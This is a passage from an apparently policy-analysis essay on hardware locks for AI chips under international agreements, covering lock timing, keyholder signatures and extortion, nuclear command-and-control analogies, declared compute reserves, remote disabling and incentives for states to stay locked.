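The keyholders could avoid this problem by lengthening the lock or by responding faster. If they really could respond within 45 days, a lock of just over 15 days would be enough. Unlike a longer lock, a faster response would not make hidden chips more valuable. To respond faster, the keyholders could agree on penalties in advance and let officials impose them without a summit. But the officials would have less time to check the evidence, so they would be more likely to punish an innocent state.

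The average time a lock holds can also be misleading. A lock that holds for 95 days two-thirds of the time and 20 days otherwise lasts 70 days on average, but with the numbers above, it would still fail a third of the time.

### Symmetry

Two rival states that agree to lock their chips have to decide which goes first. Petrie and colleagues suggest that they take turns, locking a small part of their stocks at a time. If each has 100,000 chips and one locks them all first, the other could use its 100,000 to finish a project of 3 million chip-days in 30 days. If they take turns locking 10,000 chips each, the second state will have only 10,000 unlocked chips when the first has none, and the same project would take 300 days.

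Later updates could upset this balance. Aarne and Petrie warn that a state might wait until its rivals have installed new rules, and then be the only one able to break them. Chips could report which version they are running, but the state could claim that any missing chips had been lost in transit.

Rival blocs could also make it harder for either to escape the lock alone. Aarne and Petrie suggest that each bloc could design and build the protective enclosure around the other's chips, so that each would have a reason to make the enclosure hard to defeat. They would not have each bloc build the other's licence-checking processor, because the builder could plant flaws that restricted the other bloc's chips. One alternative is to use two processors, one from each bloc, and lock the chip if their outputs differ. But a bloc that could make its own processor misbehave might still be able to stop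 its rival's chips.

If one state escapes the lock, a joint release would free the other states' chips as soon as the keyholders confirmed the escape. The escaped state would then gain a smaller lead, which helps an agreement hold in Aarne and Petrie's stability model. But a single mistaken release would end the lock for everyone. With a 1% chance of a false alarm each month, the chance of at least one mistaken release within a year is about 11%. A government that wanted its own chips unlocked might also fake evidence against a rival.

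### Expiry

An appendix to Aarne and Petrie's paper works out what could happen when a lock's rules expire. In its basic scheme, every keyholder must sign each update to the rules, and each update expires after a set time, such as three months. If no new update arrives by then, the chips shut down, so owners must install the latest rules to keep their chips running.

If chips need every keyholder's signature to keep running, any keyholder can demand concessions for signing, because every locked chip stops if negotiations fail. Aarne and Petrie consider this particularly dangerous if the keyholder that refuses to sign has secretly freed its own chips from the lock.

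To prevent this, the keyholders could extend the old rules when they cannot agree on new ones, or let the chips fall back on a more limited set of uses:

- **Extension by one signer.** No keyholder could hold the others to ransom. But after all of them had agreed to stricter rules, one could secretly extend the old rules and keep using them in some of its data centres. The chips there would have no way of knowing that an update existed.
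- **Extension by a majority.** A single cheat could no longer extend the old rules. But if there were only three keyholders, two could refuse together and make demands of the third.
- **A limited baseline.** If chips fell back on the baseline ruleset, a failed negotiation would do much less damage. Aarne and Petrie expect this to be very hard to build at first, and they doubt that major states would accept being shut out of frontier research indefinitely.

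A majority rule with a baseline looks best for crisis stability. No single enemy could stop a state's chips, and even several acting together could not stop its hospitals or banks from using approved AI systems. To prevent secret extensions, Aarne and Petrie suggest that the keyholders' signing devices could number their signatures and block any that conflict, but they leave the details of this method to later research.

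Licence length involves a similar trade-off. In the hidden-chips example, the state's main fleet could finish the forbidden project in 10 days once unlocked. If a valid licence allowed any kind of work, a state that seized the chips just after a three-month renewal could finish the project without breaking the lock. To prevent this, licences would have to last less than 10 days, so the keyholders would have to renew them at least 37 times a year instead of four. If each renewal had a 0.5% chance of failing, the yearly chance of at least one failure would rise from 2% to 17%.

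Longer licences would be safer if the chips blocked forbidden work while licensed. But Aarne and Petrie point out that a chip often cannot detect whether a computation is dangerous, because the danger may lie in what people do with the result.

Petrie and colleagues propose that states renew temporary commitments some time before they lapse, so that the others are warned if one intends to leave. If keyholders had to sign a month early, a refusal would leave a month for talks. But the state holding the chips would also know that they would stop working in a month, so the warning could itself create use-it-or-lose-it pressure.

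### What locks on nuclear weapons suggest

A permissive action link is a lock that requires a code to arm a nuclear weapon. Narang (2019), in *A New Framework for Thinking About Regional NC3?*, a paper on nuclear command, control and communications, notes that such locks delay use but cannot rule it out. They are therefore a real example of a delay safeguard, though mainly against thieves or a government's own forces.

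Leaders want nuclear weapons always to work when they order their use and never to work otherwise, which the political scientist Peter Feaver called the always/never problem. A strict lock helps with "never", but if a surprise attack kills the leaders or cuts their communications, nobody may be able to send the unlock code.

President Dwight Eisenhower responded to this danger with an authorisation, dated May 1957, that allowed some commanders to use nuclear weapons in specified circumstances if there was no time to reach the president. Feaver and Geers explain in *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit* that this arrangement is incompatible with a coded lock that the commanders cannot open themselves, because they must be able to act when nobody can reach them. A leader who wants to be sure that the weapons will work in an emergency must therefore give up some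 control beforehand.

Narang suggests that some governments would do this early in a crisis. In peacetime, Pakistan appears to keep its nuclear weapons under tight central control, with their components stored separately. If the Indian army mobilised, Pakistan would probably assemble its short-range nuclear missiles and prepare to move them towards the battlefield, possibly with few physical controls left on them. It would have to act quickly because India might soon cut its communications. Officers with little practice in handling nuclear weapons would then have to decide, under attack, whether to fire them. Narang expects North Korea to behave similarly. He presents this as a hypothesis, since governments keep these arrangements secret.

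China seems to be an exception. According to Narang, it has kept most warheads apart from its missiles and planned to hand over the ability to launch only very late, even after absorbing a nuclear attack. It can wait because it trusts its communications to survive and does not face an overwhelming conventional threat. Tight control therefore seems to lead to early release mainly when leaders fear they won't be able to loosen it later.

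A government whose chips need foreign signatures would have more reason to fear being locked out than a president who controls the codes. An attack could cut the link to the keyholders, or the keyholders could refuse to sign. The government might tell its technicians to start breaking the lock at the first sign of trouble, even if it would have preferred to wait.

Agreed emergency exceptions could make waiting safer. *A Nuclear Veto?* (Majnemer, 2025) describes a 1965 agreement on American nuclear weapons in Canada. Both governments normally had to authorise their use, but the commander of North American air defence could bypass Canada in an emergency, such as a Soviet attack on the continent. A compute treaty could similarly let a state under armed attack run its chips without the usual signatures. But a leader planning a power grab would then have a reason to invent or stage an attack.

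The keyholders could instead require fewer signatures in a crisis. *No Annihilation Without Representation*, a history of NATO's nuclear decision-making, recounts a 1963 proposal by the strategist Klaus Knorr. All 15 allies would decide by consensus in peacetime, but in wartime five would decide by majority vote. Its weakness was that three allies without nuclear weapons could outvote the United States and Britain on using them. American officials rejected any arrangement that gave each ally a veto, and NATO kept the process deliberately vague. This vagueness held the alliance together, but it would be dangerous in a compute lock because each side could expect the rules to be interpreted against it. A lower emergency threshold would reassure a state that feared a cut-off, but it would also mean that a leader planning a seizure needed fewer accomplices.

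### A declared reserve

A declared reserve is compute that a state can keep using even if the keyholders refuse to sign. It makes waiting safer, as in the two-state unlocking example, but it also gives a leader chips for a power grab without breaking a lock.

The size of a safe reserve depends on how quickly others could respond. If a dangerous project needs 3 million chip-days and the others need 90 days to stop it, the reserve must stay below about 33,000 chips, or 11% of a fleet of 300,000. If better software cuts the requirement to 1 million chip-days, the limit falls to about 11,000 chips, less than 4% of the fleet. The keyholders would have to keep shrinking the reserve as AI improved, and each cut would give the state another reason to act early.

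Rivals would also disagree about how large each side's reserve should be. If each could keep 10% of its chips, a state with a million would have a reserve of 100,000, and one with 100,000 would have 10,000. The larger state could finish the same project ten times as fast. Equal reserves would be safer in a crisis, but the larger state would object that it had more hospitals and companies to supply.

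The keyholders could limit how states connect chips as well as how many they use. The baseline ruleset does this by allowing free use only in small clusters with slow connections to the outside. This would make it harder to train a large new model, but it might not stop a leader from replacing disloyal officials with many copies of an existing one. So a reserve should probably run only approved models with safeguards that the leader cannot remove.

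A state could also divide control of the reserve at home. War on the Rocks distinguishes the legal or political authority to use a nuclear weapon from the physical ability to use it. The two-person rule divides the physical ability so that nobody can act alone. A reserve might similarly need approval from the head of government, the legislature and a court. Foreign keyholders could not switch it off, and a president could not use it alone. But a divided government might fail to release the reserve in a real emergency, and this arrangement would do little in a country where one leader already controlled all three institutions.

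### The power to disable chips

If keyholders can disable chips after a seizure, the seizure is worth less. But they might also use that power to threaten a state that has done nothing wrong, and a state that fears this could act before the keyholders acquire the power.

Suppose that staying in the agreement is worth 3 to a state and seizing its compute today is worth 2.8, so it stays. The keyholders then announce that they will gain the power to disable its chips. Once they have it, a seizure will be half as likely to work, and so worth only 1.4. The state also thinks that the keyholders may abuse this power, which would make the agreement worth nothing to it. The state would seize its compute now if it put the chance of abuse above about 7%, but once the keyholders have the power, it would do so only if it put that chance above about 53%.

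Keyholders could reduce this fear by making abuse harder. Aarne and Petrie mention licences that a chip accepts from any one of several major states. The chip would stop only if all of them refused, so no single enemy could cut a state off. But a state that held one of these keys, or had a loyal ally that did, could keep its chips licensed after a seizure. The rule may therefore protect well against extortion but do almost nothing to prevent a power grab.

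Chips that respond to tampering involve less of a trade-off. In Petrie and colleagues' design, a chip erases its secret information if somebody tries to open its enclosure, and it could also permanently disable itself. They would keep this mechanism separate from the processor that checks the rules so that nobody could trigger it remotely. A state that attacked the lock would then lose its chips, but keyholders could not use the mechanism to threaten it from abroad. Saboteurs inside a data centre might still trigger the mechanism, and a state could still misuse seized chips without opening them.

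### Benefits for states that stay locked

Keyholders can also make staying in the agreement more valuable. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that states would want to remain in a control regime to keep their access to advanced chips, which are hard to stockpile. If the computing power a given sum buys doubled every two years, a state cut off for four years would have a quarter of the computing power it could have had by replacing its chips. This loss would matter to a government that expected a long rivalry, but not to a leader who expected to win within a month.

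The same paper warns that controls on chips encourage smuggling, domestic chip industries, and AI methods that need less compute. Each would make the promised access less valuable over time. Promises of better terms would run into the commitment problem.

A state needs less trust in others when a model already runs on its own chips. Petrie and colleagues describe how a leading developer could put its model on another state's locked chips, giving that state private access that the developer could not withdraw. The state could use the model but not copy or alter it. It could keep using the model during a dispute with the keyholders, but would probably lose it if it tried to break the lock, because tampering would erase the chips' secrets. Ordinary gifts and promises lack this combination, though the arrangement would work only if the chips could run the model without a current licence.

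Permanent access to an approved model would become less valuable as newer models appeared, so it could not keep a state in the agreement forever. It is also risky, because people may discover how to misuse a model long after its approval, when nobody can withdraw it. A leader might use an approved model to run ministries and watch opponents without breaking the lock on the chips, in which case the safeguards on the model would matter more than the lock.
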